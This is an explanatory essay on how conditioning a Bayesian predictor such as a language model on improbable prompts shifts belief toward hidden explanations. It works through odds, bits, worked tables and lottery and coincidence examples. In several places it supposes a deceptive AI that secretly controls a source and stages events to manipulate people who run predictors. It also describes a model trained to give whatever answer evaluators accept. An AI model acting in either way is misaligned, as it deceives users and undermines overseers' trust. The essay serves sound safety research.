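# Improbable conditionals and the explanations a Bayesian predictor infers for them

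## What does it mean to condition a predictor on an observation?

In AI safety research, a predictor is a model that gives probabilities for the next observation, given earlier ones, and has no other objective. The main practical example is the large language model, which developers first train on a large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Users steer a predictor with a prompt, the text it has to continue. The prompt is a condition, meaning an observation that the predictor takes as given. Since at least 2022, researchers have worried about very improbable conditions, because an accurate predictor has to account for everything that could have produced such text, and the most likely source may be one that the user did not want or think of.

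Suppose the prompt is the start of a news report, with today's date, the name of a respectable newspaper, and the headline "Researchers publish complete solution to AI alignment". AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend them to pursue, and it remains unsolved. An accurate predictor's only task is to continue the text in the most likely way, though the user probably hopes for the solution or at least a good summary of it. If there was a real breakthrough, technical detail and quotations from experts would follow. But the same headline could also introduce a short story, an April Fools' joke, or an excited article about a paper that other researchers will refute within a week.

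Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, tried a similar prompt on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, giving it only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with an expression of regret that no single solution exists, followed by generalities about defining an AI system's goals. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title written in 2023 would most likely have discussed what a solution might involve without containing one.

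### Prior, posterior and the step between them

A prior probability is the probability a predictor gives to some state of the world before an observation, and a posterior probability is the one it gives afterwards. Conditioning is the step from the prior to the posterior. Suppose that 30 out of 100 mornings follow a rainy night, and that rain always leaves the street wet. A cleaning truck wets the street on 7 of the other 70 mornings. Conditioning on a wet street means discarding the 63 mornings when the street was dry. Of the 37 that remain, 30 had rain, so the probability of rain rises from 30% to about 81%. If the lawn behind the house gets wet whenever it rains and at no other time, the predictor should now also give a wet lawn a probability of about 81%.

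In symbols, with *h* for a state of the world and *o* for the observation, the first step is Bayes' rule:

P(h | o) = P(o | h) × P(h) / P(o)

The second step turns the revised probabilities into a prediction, by averaging over the states:

P(next | o) = sum over all h of P(next | h, o) × P(h | o)

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a whole training set in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They write the posterior as P<sub>n</sub>(·) = P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>), where P<sub>0</sub> is the prior and D<sub>n</sub> is a dataset of n observations, and propose training a predictor to approximate this posterior.

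Dividing by P(o) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, however small P(o) is, provided it is above zero. Even for an improbable prompt, the predictor must therefore treat the observation as having happened and spread all of its probability over states of the world that could have produced it, even if every one of them was improbable beforehand. With the alignment headline, the low prior probability of a breakthrough is not enough to make it an unlikely explanation, because the other ways for that headline to appear may be improbable too.

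### The camera and the hidden states behind it

Hubinger and colleagues picture a predictor as a kind of Bayesian network, a set of variables in which the value of each one affects the probabilities of others. Most of the variables are hidden states, aspects of the world that the predictor never observes directly. It observes the world only through a "camera", their word for any process that turns the world into data. A literal camera doesn't record the wall it is mounted on, but the predictor still needs some model of that wall, and of much else outside the frame, because anything there could affect what the camera shows.

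For a language model, the camera is the whole route from events to training data: people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and split it into tokens. No prompt can condition on an event that leaves no trace along this route. Even the date is a hidden state that the model has to estimate, since text often carries no reliable mark of when someone wrote it. On this view, prompting a model means sampling from the worlds in which the prompt's exact words ended up in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues note that these worlds exist only in the model's probabilities and are unrelated to parallel universes in physics.

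Back inference is reasoning from an observation to the hidden states that probably produced it. It often runs backwards in time. If a predictor has to assume that someone discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it should also conclude that the treasure was there yesterday. Conditioning on the find changes only the predictor's probabilities about the past, which makes it different from intervening on the world. A person who buries a chest in Toronto changes the world from then on but learns nothing about what was in the ground before.

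A predictor's inferences depend on the information it already has. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this by conditioning on the first author, Evan Hubinger, moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, which would be a mistake because he grew up in the Bay Area. A predictor with a great deal of information about him can rule out that motive and perhaps most other everyday ones, and it might infer an earthquake instead. Earthquakes are so hard to foresee that even a very advanced model would not have predicted one, so the high probability it previously gave to his staying is not evidence against an earthquake.

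So a predictor that knows more can infer a stranger world, because it has already ruled out the ordinary reasons for a move and only surprising ones are left. This also means that the person writing a prompt cannot tell from its wording which explanation the predictor will settle on. For example, someone who knows as little about Hubinger as the first predictor would be baffled when the well-informed one inferred an earthquake.

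All this describes an idealized predictor. Hubinger and colleagues told a reader on the AI Alignment Forum that the network and the back inference are "conceptual handles" and that they do not expect to find either literally inside a model. How far real models behave as if they made such inferences is an empirical question.

### Why a prompt cannot fix the facts

The standard example of the difference between camera footage and the world comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment theory. Several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts extremely well what they will show. In one possible future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras. The frames are identical in both cases, so we can't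 distinguish the two futures from a prediction of the frames.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK is short for the 2021 report's title) describes a subtler theft, in which the robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Nobody has touched the cameras this time, and the recording is accurate, but the frames after the swap show the fake.

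A user can tell the model to assume that tomorrow's frames show a diamond, instead of asking it to predict them. The model then keeps every future with those frames, including the thefts, and weights each by how probable it was and how reliably it yields the frames. The user would like to assume that the diamond is in the vault, but the model has no input for that. Hubinger and colleagues call a condition on what a data source shows, rather than on what is true in the world, an observation conditional. The undisturbed diamond is the ordinary explanation of the frames, meaning the one that involves no deception or interference. The screen and the fake are hidden explanations, in which something undisclosed produced the observation.

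Text works the same way. A prompt containing the words "New York Times" establishes only that those words appear, and people write them in many places. Developers could do better by training a model on text labelled with its web address, so that a user could condition on an article at the newspaper's own site. But the label is also an observation, and it could be fake or wrong. Adding "this report is true" to the alignment headline helps even less, since hoaxers write such sentences too.

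When Hubinger and colleagues put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) in front of their title, GPT-3.5's output no longer expressed reservations. It was the introduction to a report that promised a full solution to alignment. They point out that they could be sure only that the model had predicted an article claiming to solve alignment, and couldn't tell whether the article was also the model's best attempt at solving it.

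Training alone cannot be relied on to make a model report what it takes to be true, so asking it directly is not a dependable way around this problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish observable variables, which an agent can access immediately, from latent ones, which it can at best infer. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and now reads "no wind" in any weather. An honest system that knows about the jam should give its best guess about the actual wind. A system could instead learn to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept as correct, and as long as the evaluators are right throughout training, both systems earn the same rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy can guarantee the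 honest system if it looks only at behaviour, even when the feedback contains no errors. The theorem does not show that training will produce the dishonest system, and it does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internal workings.

Bengio and colleagues want to build the distinction into the data. Their system would store most text in the form "this source claimed X", with the date and venue, and would treat "X is true" as a separate hidden variable with its own probability. A Flat Earth Society page would then be strong evidence that the society made a claim but very weak evidence about the Earth. A user could ask how likely the fact itself is, or condition on it. So the restriction to observation conditionals comes from how developers train present language models, and other predictors might not have it. Bengio and colleagues have so far specified what the labelling must achieve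 but not supplied an algorithm for it. They grant that eliciting latent knowledge is not fully solved, but argue that their safety guarantees do not need a full solution. Friedl and colleagues hold that their own results cover this design too.

### Why anyone would ask for the unlikely

Given these difficulties, a cautious user might stick to probable conditions. These are enough for many tasks, such as drafting a routine letter.

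Hubinger and colleagues hope to use predictors for AI safety research by having them predict what capable human researchers would write. If the condition is an ordinary day at present, the best prediction is ordinary present-day research, even if the model could write something far better, because nobody in the world it is predicting would. To get better research, the user has to describe circumstances in which it would appear. One way is to ask for a prediction of the future, such as what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050. Another is to describe a present in which the breakthrough has already happened, as the alignment headline does. This second condition is very improbable, and it becomes more improbable the further the research exceeds what people would have produced anyway, since a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year.

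The post *Conditioning Generative Models* gives an extreme example. Its prompt describes a world that bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2% of its economic output on the alignment problem. These policies are still in place in the year 4000, when researchers produce a textbook on how to align superhuman AI. Others spend a century checking its proofs, and the prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin.

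That world is improbable for a reason that has little to do with alignment. The post concedes that it describes an unlikely world only because nobody knows how to describe a likely one in detail. The user includes details such as the transistor limit and the spending target to keep dangerous AI out of the story, but each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole description or leave it unchanged.

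A reader of the post worried that, even if the present world is safe, a future that is very unlikely given that world will get more of its probability from other pasts. In one such past, a deceptive AI took over a few years ago and has been staging odd events ever since, so that people with predictors will simulate it and let its influence into their own world. A respondent disputed part of this reasoning because a model's prior comes from its training data and need not favour such scenarios. The respondent also asked why, given the same observations, the staged world should be more probable than one in which people simply happened to do something strange, which is a question about the relative odds of the two worlds.

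## How does an unlikely observation shift belief toward hidden explanations?

Whether a staged world is more probable than an honest but strange one depends on how probable each was beforehand and on how probable each makes the observation. The odds form of Bayes' rule is the simplest way to combine these two comparisons. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4.

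Take the alignment headline again, and suppose for now that it has only two possible explanations. On the ordinary explanation, the headline came out of the normal workings of research and journalism. On the hidden explanation, an AI secretly controls the source. The calculation needs three numbers:

- *m* is the predictor's prior probability for the hidden explanation, which leaves 1 − *m* for the ordinary one.
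- *x* is the probability of the observation if the ordinary explanation holds.
- *s* is the probability of the observation if the hidden explanation holds.

The improbability of a breakthrough belongs in *x*. The ordinary explanation has a high prior because newspapers are rarely secretly controlled by an AI, but it makes this particular headline very unlikely.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each explanation:

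P(hidden | o) = m × s / P(o)

P(ordinary | o) = (1 − m) × x / P(o)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(o), which is the same in both:

posterior odds of the hidden explanation = m / (1 − m) × s / x

The first fraction is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the observation multiplies those odds. The probability corresponding to any odds is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

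We can check this with the earlier wet street example. The prior odds of rain are 30 to 70 and the likelihood ratio is 10 (1 divided by 7/70), so the posterior odds are 300 to 70, which is again a probability of about 81%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives from the rule that if a hypothesis gives two observations the same probability, the one that was less probable overall supports it more. A hidden explanation can therefore gain a lot of support without predicting anything remarkable, if the ordinary explanation predicts the observation badly. When *s* is smaller than *x*, however, the observation counts against the hidden explanation.

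### Counting in bits

Multiplying odds becomes addition if we take logarithms. With base 2, the unit is the bit, one halving of probability:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + log₂(1/x) − log₂(1/s)

An observation shifts the log odds toward the hidden explanation by its surprisal under the ordinary explanation minus its surprisal under the hidden one. If the surprisals are 10 bits and 3 bits, the shift is 7 bits.

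The statistician I. J. Good calls this shift the weight of evidence. In *Weight of Evidence*, he recalls that Alan Turing used the same quantity for codebreaking in 1941, with base-10 logarithms. Turing named the unit a "ban" and a tenth of it a "deciban", which is about a third of a bit. Good describes the deciban as about the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive.

### A worked table

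Suppose the predictor gives the hidden explanation a prior of 1 in 10,000, so it starts 13.3 bits behind. Suppose also that the controlling AI is certain to produce the observation, so *s* = 1.

| *x* | Likelihood ratio | Evidence in bits | Posterior odds (hidden : ordinary) | Posterior probability of the hidden explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 1 : 100 | 1% |
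| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 : 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 16.6 | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 100 : 1 | 99% |

The odds of the hidden explanation rise tenfold with each row, but its probability rises unevenly. An observation with a one in a hundred chance leaves the hidden explanation at 1%, which many users would ignore. Most of the change happens between *x* = 0.001 and *x* = 0.00001, where the probability goes from 9% to 91%. A user who makes a prompt a little more ambitious each time might therefore see no sign of trouble for a long while, then a lot of it within a few steps.

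The post *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, written under Evan Hubinger's mentorship, uses this calculation with *s* = 1 and describes the result as a "1:x update" in favour of a manipulative AI. This is a strong assumption, because the AI must do more than want to influence people who run predictors, as the AI in the staged world does. It must also foresee which conditions they will choose and be able to arrange events to match them with a probability of about 1.

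If that assumption is wrong, the numbers change a lot. In the row with *x* = 0.0001, lowering *s* to 0.01 means that an AI in control of the source would produce this observation only one time in a hundred. The likelihood ratio then drops from 10,000 to 100, and the posterior probability from 50% to 1%. To get back to 50%, *x* would have to be one in a million. Hubinger and colleagues also take *s* to be roughly one for a malign superintelligence that knows what users will condition on, and they acknowledge in a footnote that with a smaller *s* a user could safely condition on less probable observations. For most observations *s* is far below 0.01, because a deceiver could have produced so many other things.

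The hidden explanation can still become the more likely one when *s* is small, because the shift in belief depends only on the ratio of *s* to *x*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The flaw is the hidden explanation, so *m* and *s* are both 0.001, and *x* is one in a billion. The catastrophe's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe happens, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

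They consider the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the probability of the event as easily as raise it. They agree in general, but reply that when *x* is extremely small, practically any value of *s* will be larger. This is why a catastrophe can favor a vague explanation over a precise one, since a flaw in the argument predicts very little while a sound argument makes the catastrophe almost impossible.

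Ord and colleagues also cite some evidence for their *m*, a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. No comparable record exists for AI systems that secretly control newspapers, so the *m* of 1 in 10,000 in the table is only an illustration.

### Why the user's choice matters

A predictor that only observes the world should not drift towards hidden explanations. Good reports Turing's result that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis is 1. In his example, a die may be loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and every other throw multiplies them by 4/5. If the die is fair, the average factor per throw is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1.

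The same holds for the headline. If the ordinary explanation is true, observations that strongly favour the hidden one still occur, but rarely enough that the many small factors in the other direction balance them.

This balance depends on observations occurring at their natural rates. A user who writes a prompt can supply the observation in the bottom row of the table every time, however rarely it would occur naturally. This is like reporting only the sixes from a fair die to someone who assumes they are hearing every throw.

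### A cap on how surprised the predictor can be

The term P(o), which cancelled out of the odds, is the total probability that the predictor gives to the observation. With two explanations it is

P(o) = (1 − m) × x + m × s

Neither term can be negative, so P(*o*) is at least *m* × *s*, however small *x* is. With *m* = 0.0001 and *s* = 1, the predictor gives the observation a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, even if it is impossible on the ordinary explanation. Ord and colleagues use the same formula to revise a probability of one in a billion to one in a million.

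Surprise, in the technical sense, is the number of bits an observation costs, log₂(1/P(o)). *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) derives the general bound for a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages several models of where its data come from. The mixture's surprise is at most the surprise of any one of its models, plus the logarithm of one over that model's prior weight. In the present notation:

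surprise ≤ log₂(1/m) + log₂(1/s)

For the table, the cap on surprisal is 13.3 bits. In the bottom row, the observation has a surprisal of 19.9 bits under the ordinary explanation alone, but just under 13.3 bits under the whole predictor. The cap is normally useful, because adding a model with a small prior barely worsens the mixture's predictions and limits how bad they can get. Here it also means that one explanation with a tiny prior can dominate the predictions when the others fail.

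Because of the cap, the predictor's probability for a prompt is a poor guide to how plausible the prompt is in an honest world. P(o) is 0.000101 when *x* = 0.000001, and it would fall only to 0.0001 if *x* were zero. Once most of the probability comes from the hidden explanation, a user who could see P(o) would learn little about *x* from it. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same limit when they observe that the probability of a superintelligent AI already existing and having "spoofed everything" stays essentially constant whatever the condition.

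### Where the lost weight goes

So far the hidden explanation has had no competition, but the headline could also be a hoax, a piece of fiction or a misprint. Give each rival its own prior and likelihood, *m*₁ and *s*₁ for the first, *m*₂ and *s*₂ for the second, and so on. After the observation, the weight of each rival is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The odds between two rivals are therefore

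(m₁ × s₁) / (m₂ × s₂)

and *x* appears nowhere in them. The improbability of the observation on the ordinary explanation determines how much weight leaves that explanation. The rivals' own priors and likelihoods determine how they share it.

Suppose a hoax has a prior of 0.01 and would produce this headline one time in ten, while an AI-controlled source has a prior of one in a million and would certainly produce it. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.001 and 0.000001, so the hoax is 1,000 times as likely as the AI-controlled source.

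| *x* | Ordinary explanation | Hoax | AI-controlled source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The observation does make the AI-controlled source about a thousand times more probable, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, raising it from one in a million to one in a thousand. But its probability can't go any higher, however small *x* becomes, because almost all the probability that the ordinary explanation loses goes to the hoax. In the bottom row, the AI is as probable as the ordinary explanation, but the continuation a user reads would almost certainly be a hoax.

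When *x* is one in a billion, leaving out the hoax and comparing only the AI with the ordinary explanation would raise the AI's posterior probability from 0.1% to 99.9%.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares only "natural" worlds with manipulated ones. Its 1:x update is still correct for the odds between those two because, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, the relative odds of several suspects are right however the remaining probability is divided among everyone else. But a user cannot work out from those odds how likely the AI is overall.

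E. T. Jaynes gives a similar warning in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability theory. Mrs Stewart reportedly guessed cards far better than chance. A calculation that compares only telepathy with chance makes telepathy almost certain. Jaynes then adds deception as a third explanation, and counts honest errors in the records as deception. He thought deception was more probable than telepathy to begin with, and it could produce the reported scores about as easily. He therefore concludes that the less probable the scores are by chance, the more a reader should believe in deception.

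The same observation can also favor different rival explanations at different times. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely source was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly a computer. Average players were no more capable of such a game in 1990 than in 2022, but the prior times the likelihood had risen for the machine explanation. A similar shift should occur for impressive research as AI systems write more and better text.

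A rival explanation doesn't have to involve deception. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model asked to assume extraordinary alignment research exists today might infer a world where the field is further along than in ours. If that world is not too improbable, it limits how improbable the whole scenario can be, and so how strange the predictions get. The user would, in effect, have found an honest world with a larger *x* than expected.

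### Rare events and their least unlikely causes

The largest product takes most of the weight, which resembles a principle from large deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies very rare events in large systems. For many quantities, the probability of an unusual value *a* shrinks roughly as e<sup>−nI(a)</sup>, where *n* is the size of the system and the rate function I(a) measures how unusual the value is. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a rare event can happen in several ways, the way with the smallest rate determines its probability, up to comparatively small corrections. This happens because one term in a sum of exponentials is usually much larger than the rest.

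Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin 1,000 times and reports that at least 60% were heads. The rate function for coins, which Burenev and colleagues derive, is about 0.020 at 60% and 0.082 at 70%. Multiplying the difference by 1,000 and exponentiating shows that 70% heads is less probable than 60% by a factor of about 10<sup>27</sup>. Anyone who believes the report should therefore expect a figure barely above 60%.

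A prompt that asks for at least a certain level of achievement should tend to work the same way. The most probable document with "full solution" in its title is one that only just provides a full solution, or doesn't provide one at all.

David Steinsaltz describes a less obvious case in Nautilus' *How to Build a Probability Microscope*. A telephone network serves callers and video gamers, who use the same total capacity on average, although each gamer uses five lines at once. When the network is overloaded, the gamers are always using about 8% more lines. Fewer people have to connect at once to cause an overload if each needs five lines, so this is the most likely way for one to happen.

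An unlikely event will take its least unlikely route, which depends on how rare extreme inputs are. Wang and Samorodnitsky (2025), in *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes*, contrast two patterns. If extreme inputs are exceedingly rare, the typical cause is a "conspiracy", in which all the inputs shift slightly in the same direction. If the inputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly so, the typical cause is a "catastrophe". In the processes they study, a single enormous input then produces the rare event while the others behave normally.

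Even among honest explanations for an astonishing year of alignment research, a predictor has a similar choice. It could infer that hundreds of researchers each did a little better than expected, or that one person had an extraordinary idea. The probability it assigns to each depends on how it models research, and the two explanations would lead to very different continuations.

The theorems concern systems that grow without limit, and a predictor's list of explanations is not such a system. Their arithmetic still applies when the explanations' probabilities differ greatly in size, because the largest then makes up most of the total. This no longer holds when many explanations have similar probabilities. Jaynes thought perhaps 100 different deceptions were worth considering in the telepathy case, and a hundred explanations with a probability of 0.5% each make up half of the total.

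### Sampling a world or choosing the most probable one

What the user reads depends on how the predictor turns its posterior distribution into text. The usual method is sampling, in which each possible continuation appears with the probability the predictor assigns it. This is equivalent to drawing one explanation at random, according to its posterior weight, and then writing what would follow if that explanation were true. At *x* = 0.001 in the first table, the hidden explanation has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. So on average, ten samples in eleven would come from the honest world and one from the world where an AI controls the source, rather than every sample being slightly manipulative.

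A 9% risk might be acceptable to a user who needs only one answer, but the chance of getting at least one sample from the hidden explanation grows with the number of samples. It is 65% for eleven independent samples and 99% for fifty. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about a plan to split alignment research into many separate runs. If each run has probability *p* of producing a deceptive AI's output, a user can expect only about 1/*p* runs before getting such an output.

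They add that the danger need not grow with the number of samples if the user is uncertain but the model is not. Suppose a user assigns the hidden explanation a probability of 9%, but the model has enough information to determine whether it is true. All the samples will then come from the same kind of world, and the chance that they are all bad is 9% whether the user takes one or a thousand.

The alternative to sampling is to take the single most probable explanation and write only what follows from it. In the first table, this method would give the ordinary explanation every time until *x* fell to about 0.0001, then the hidden one every time. Sampling has some risk of giving the hidden explanation in every row.

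At a temperature of zero, which Hubinger and colleagues used for their GPT-3.5 examples, a language model always picks the most probable next token. This resembles the second method, but the most probable token need not come from the most probable explanation. Suppose the hidden explanation has its 9% probability, honest authors are equally likely to begin their article with any of 25 words, and the controlling AI would choose one of those words 90% of the time. Weighting the two forecasts by the probabilities of their explanations gives that word a probability of about 12% and every other word less than 4%, so at temperature zero the model will always write that word.

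The word then becomes part of the text from which the predictor infers an explanation. It is 22.5 times as probable under the hidden explanation as under the ordinary one, so it raises the odds of the hidden explanation from 1:10 to 2.25:1, or from a probability of 9% to 69%. Sampling would have chosen that word only 12% of the time, and the hidden explanation's probability, averaged over all the words sampling might have chosen, would still have been 9%.

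## Why do most unlikely observations raise no suspicion?

Almost any text longer than a sentence or two is less probable than the observations in the tables above. Suppose that an accurate predictor's surprisal on a news article averages 3 bits per token. A 500-token article then has a total surprisal of 1,500 bits, yet 13.3 bits were enough to make an AI-controlled source with a prior of 1 in 10,000 as probable as the ordinary explanation. If a small *x* were sufficient by itself, the predictor would have to assign a high probability to deception for every ordinary recipe and football report.

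It has no reason to, because the odds shift by the ratio of *s* to *x*, and for most texts *s* is about as small as *x*. We can see why by separating the news in an article from the details of how the article presents it. For either explanation *h*,

P(text | h) = P(news | h) × P(details | news, h)

The details include the reporter's name, the order of the paragraphs and every choice between words like "begin" and "start". An AI that secretly controlled the newspaper would have to choose these details too. If it imitates the newspaper's reporters well, it will choose any particular set of details about as often as they would, so the second factor is the same under both explanations and cancels. This removes perhaps 1,490 of the 1,500 bits. Only the other 10, which measure how improbable the news itself is, can count as evidence of a trick.

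Imagining an AI that aimed to write exactly these 500 tokens and was certain to succeed doesn't make the article suspicious. For that AI *s* = 1, but we could imagine a similar AI for every other possible article, and they would all have to share the prior *m*. With 2<sup>1,500</sup> possible articles, each AI gets only 1/2<sup>1,500</sup> of *m*, which cancels the gain in *s*.

### The lottery

A newspaper that reports lottery results correctly 99% of the time announces that ticket 4,217 has won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. Readers can reasonably believe the report, even though the ticket had only one chance in 10,000 of winning and the newspaper makes a mistake one time in a hundred. If comparing those two probabilities were enough to show that a mistake is much more likely, nobody should ever believe a lottery result.

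The reader has overlooked how likely a mistaken newspaper was to name ticket 4,217. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the tickets, that probability is also one in 10,000. The hidden explanation here is that the report is false, with *m* = 0.01. Since *s* and *x* are equal, the odds do not change, and the report is still 99% credible.

Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, used lotteries in this way in the 1760s. He was answering David Hume, who had weighed the improbability of a miracle against the improbability of false testimony. The philosopher John Earman reprints the reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price considers the complete order in which 50,000 tickets come out of the wheel. There are 50,000 × 49,999 × 49,998 × ... × 1 possible orders, so any one of them has a surprisal of about 708,000 bits, yet people believe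 even the most ordinary report of it. He adds that numerical order, from 1 to 50,000, was just as likely as the order in which the tickets came out.

Price also saw when this reasoning fails. He writes that we would immediately believe that number 1,500 was the first drawn, but would hesitate if we heard it was number 1. The two draws are equally probable, but someone inventing a result to cause a stir is more likely to pick number 1. In the newspaper example, suppose that one false report in ten names ticket number 1, or that every false report names a ticket belonging to the editor.

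| Which ticket a false report names | Ticket in the report | *s* | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ticket, with equal probability | 4,217 | 0.0001 | 1 | 99% |
| Number 1, one time in ten | 1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The editor's ticket, every time | The editor's | About 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |

The newspaper is equally reliable in all three rows, and *x* is always 0.0001. In the last row, all the false reports name the editor's ticket, so a report that named anybody else's would be certain to be true.

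A source's knowledge can matter as much as its motives. Price imagines a group of people who bet on a particular number before the draw. If someone who knows about the bet tells them their number came up, they will doubt it, even if that person has no stake in the outcome. They will believe the same report from a stranger who has never heard of the bet, since the stranger had no reason to pick that number unless it was true.

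Price overgeneralized, however, when he claimed that a report from an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten always makes an event 90% credible, no matter how improbable the event was. Earman gives a counterexample with an urn that contains one white ball and 999 black ones. An honest witness who mistakes the colour of one ball in ten reports a white ball. The probability that the ball was white is 1 in 112. There are only two colours to report, so every mistake about a black ball produces the report "white". In the lottery, a mistake could have named any of 9,999 wrong tickets.

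A ticked box on a form is like the urn, because almost any mistake could have produced it, while a long, specific account is more like the lottery. This is one reason adding detail to a prompt does not always make it more suspicious, even though each detail makes it less probable.

### What people count as a coincidence

Someone who finds ten coins in a row on a table, all showing heads, will probably assume that somebody arranged them. If the coins landed at random, the probability of this row was 1 in 1,024, the same as for any particular mix of heads and tails. Suppose that somebody arranges the coins on one table in 1,000, and that half of these people choose all heads. The likelihood ratio is then 512, so seeing all heads raises the probability that somebody arranged the coins from 0.1% to 34%. A mixed row would leave that probability about the same or lower it, because people who arrange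 coins rarely choose a mixed row.

People seem to make this comparison without any training in probability. On September 11, 2002, a year after the attacks on New York, the state's three-digit lottery came up 9-1-1. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, point out that this result had a probability of 1 in 1,000. Every other possible result was equally likely, and most would have attracted no attention. They define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to our current beliefs about causes, though not necessarily by enough to make us accept it, and they reject the common view that a coincidence is just an unlikely event. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the coincidence is.

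For coin flips, they compare a fair coin with one whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. Every possible number of heads in *n* flips is then equally probable under the alternative, so the likelihood ratio is

1 / ((n + 1) × P(number of heads | fair coin))

Improbability alone doesn't determine whether a result is evidence against a fair coin. A fair coin has a 6.3% chance of giving four heads in four flips and a slightly lower chance, 5.8%, of giving exactly 15 heads in 23 flips. But a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value is 3.2 times as likely as a fair coin to give the four heads, and only 0.7 times as likely to give the 15. The less probable result is therefore weak evidence that the coin is fair.

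Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested the definition on about 100 Stanford students. Some read about people who tried to influence coin flips with their minds, and others read about drugs intended to change the sex of unborn rats. Both groups saw the same eight results, ranging from 47 to 99 heads or male rats out of 100. Some students in each group chose between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence", while the rest rated how likely it was that the power or the drug worked.

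The students accepted the drug on much weaker evidence than the psychic power, and 63 male rats convinced them of the drug about as well as 87 heads convinced them of the power. When one group of students rated a power or drug as more likely to be real, fewer students in the other group called the result a coincidence (correlation −0.98). The researchers estimated from the choices that the typical student started with a prior of 0.0004 for the psychic power and 0.23 for the drug. A result of 70 out of 100 has a likelihood ratio of about 430, which would raise the probability of the psychic power to only 15% and that of the drug to 99%.

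In another experiment, 93 students imagined meeting groups of people and rated how big a coincidence their birthdays were. They rated four people born on August 3 as a bigger coincidence than four born on the 17th of different months, and rated those as a bigger coincidence than four born on different days in January. The likelihood ratio predicts this order because a rule that admits only people born on the 17th allows 12 dates, so it makes each date more probable than a rule that admits anyone born in January, which allows 31. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96, and this correlation disappeared when the researchers removed the effect of how many dates a rule allows.

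For lists of supposedly unrelated birthdays, the model wrongly predicted that longer lists would seem less of a coincidence. The students rated them as more of one. When the researchers asked 73 other students to explain their ratings, 23 said the dates were spread too evenly over the year. The researchers had in fact taken each date from a different month, and eight random birthdays all fall in different months only about 5% of the time. A user who invents "random" details for a prompt could easily leave a similar pattern, and a good predictor might notice it.

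A third experiment, using maps of bombs falling on London, gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.98. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of coincidences (here *s*/*x*) accurately, and that when coincidences mislead them, it is because they give the alternative too high a prior (here *m*).

Later work broadly supports the idea that what counts as a coincidence depends on the available explanations. *Coincidence judgment in causal reasoning* (2020) reports four experiments that used real coincidences from a diary study. The results fitted a definition of coincidences as surprising repetitions that people attribute to chance because they have found no more plausible cause. Cao and Feigenson (2022) found that even young children recognise a coincidence as several events with no explanation for why they occurred together. Only older children, like adults, also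 considered the number of events.

### Arbitrary details and useful ones

Unlike the people in these experiments, who did not choose what they observed, a user chooses what goes into a prompt. Suppose the prompt describes a region's weather over 30 days, with rain on August 14, sun on August 15, rain on August 16 and so on. If rain and sun are equally likely each day, whatever happened the day before, the sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. It should still raise no suspicion, because an AI that controlled the source would have no reason to prefer this sequence to any other.

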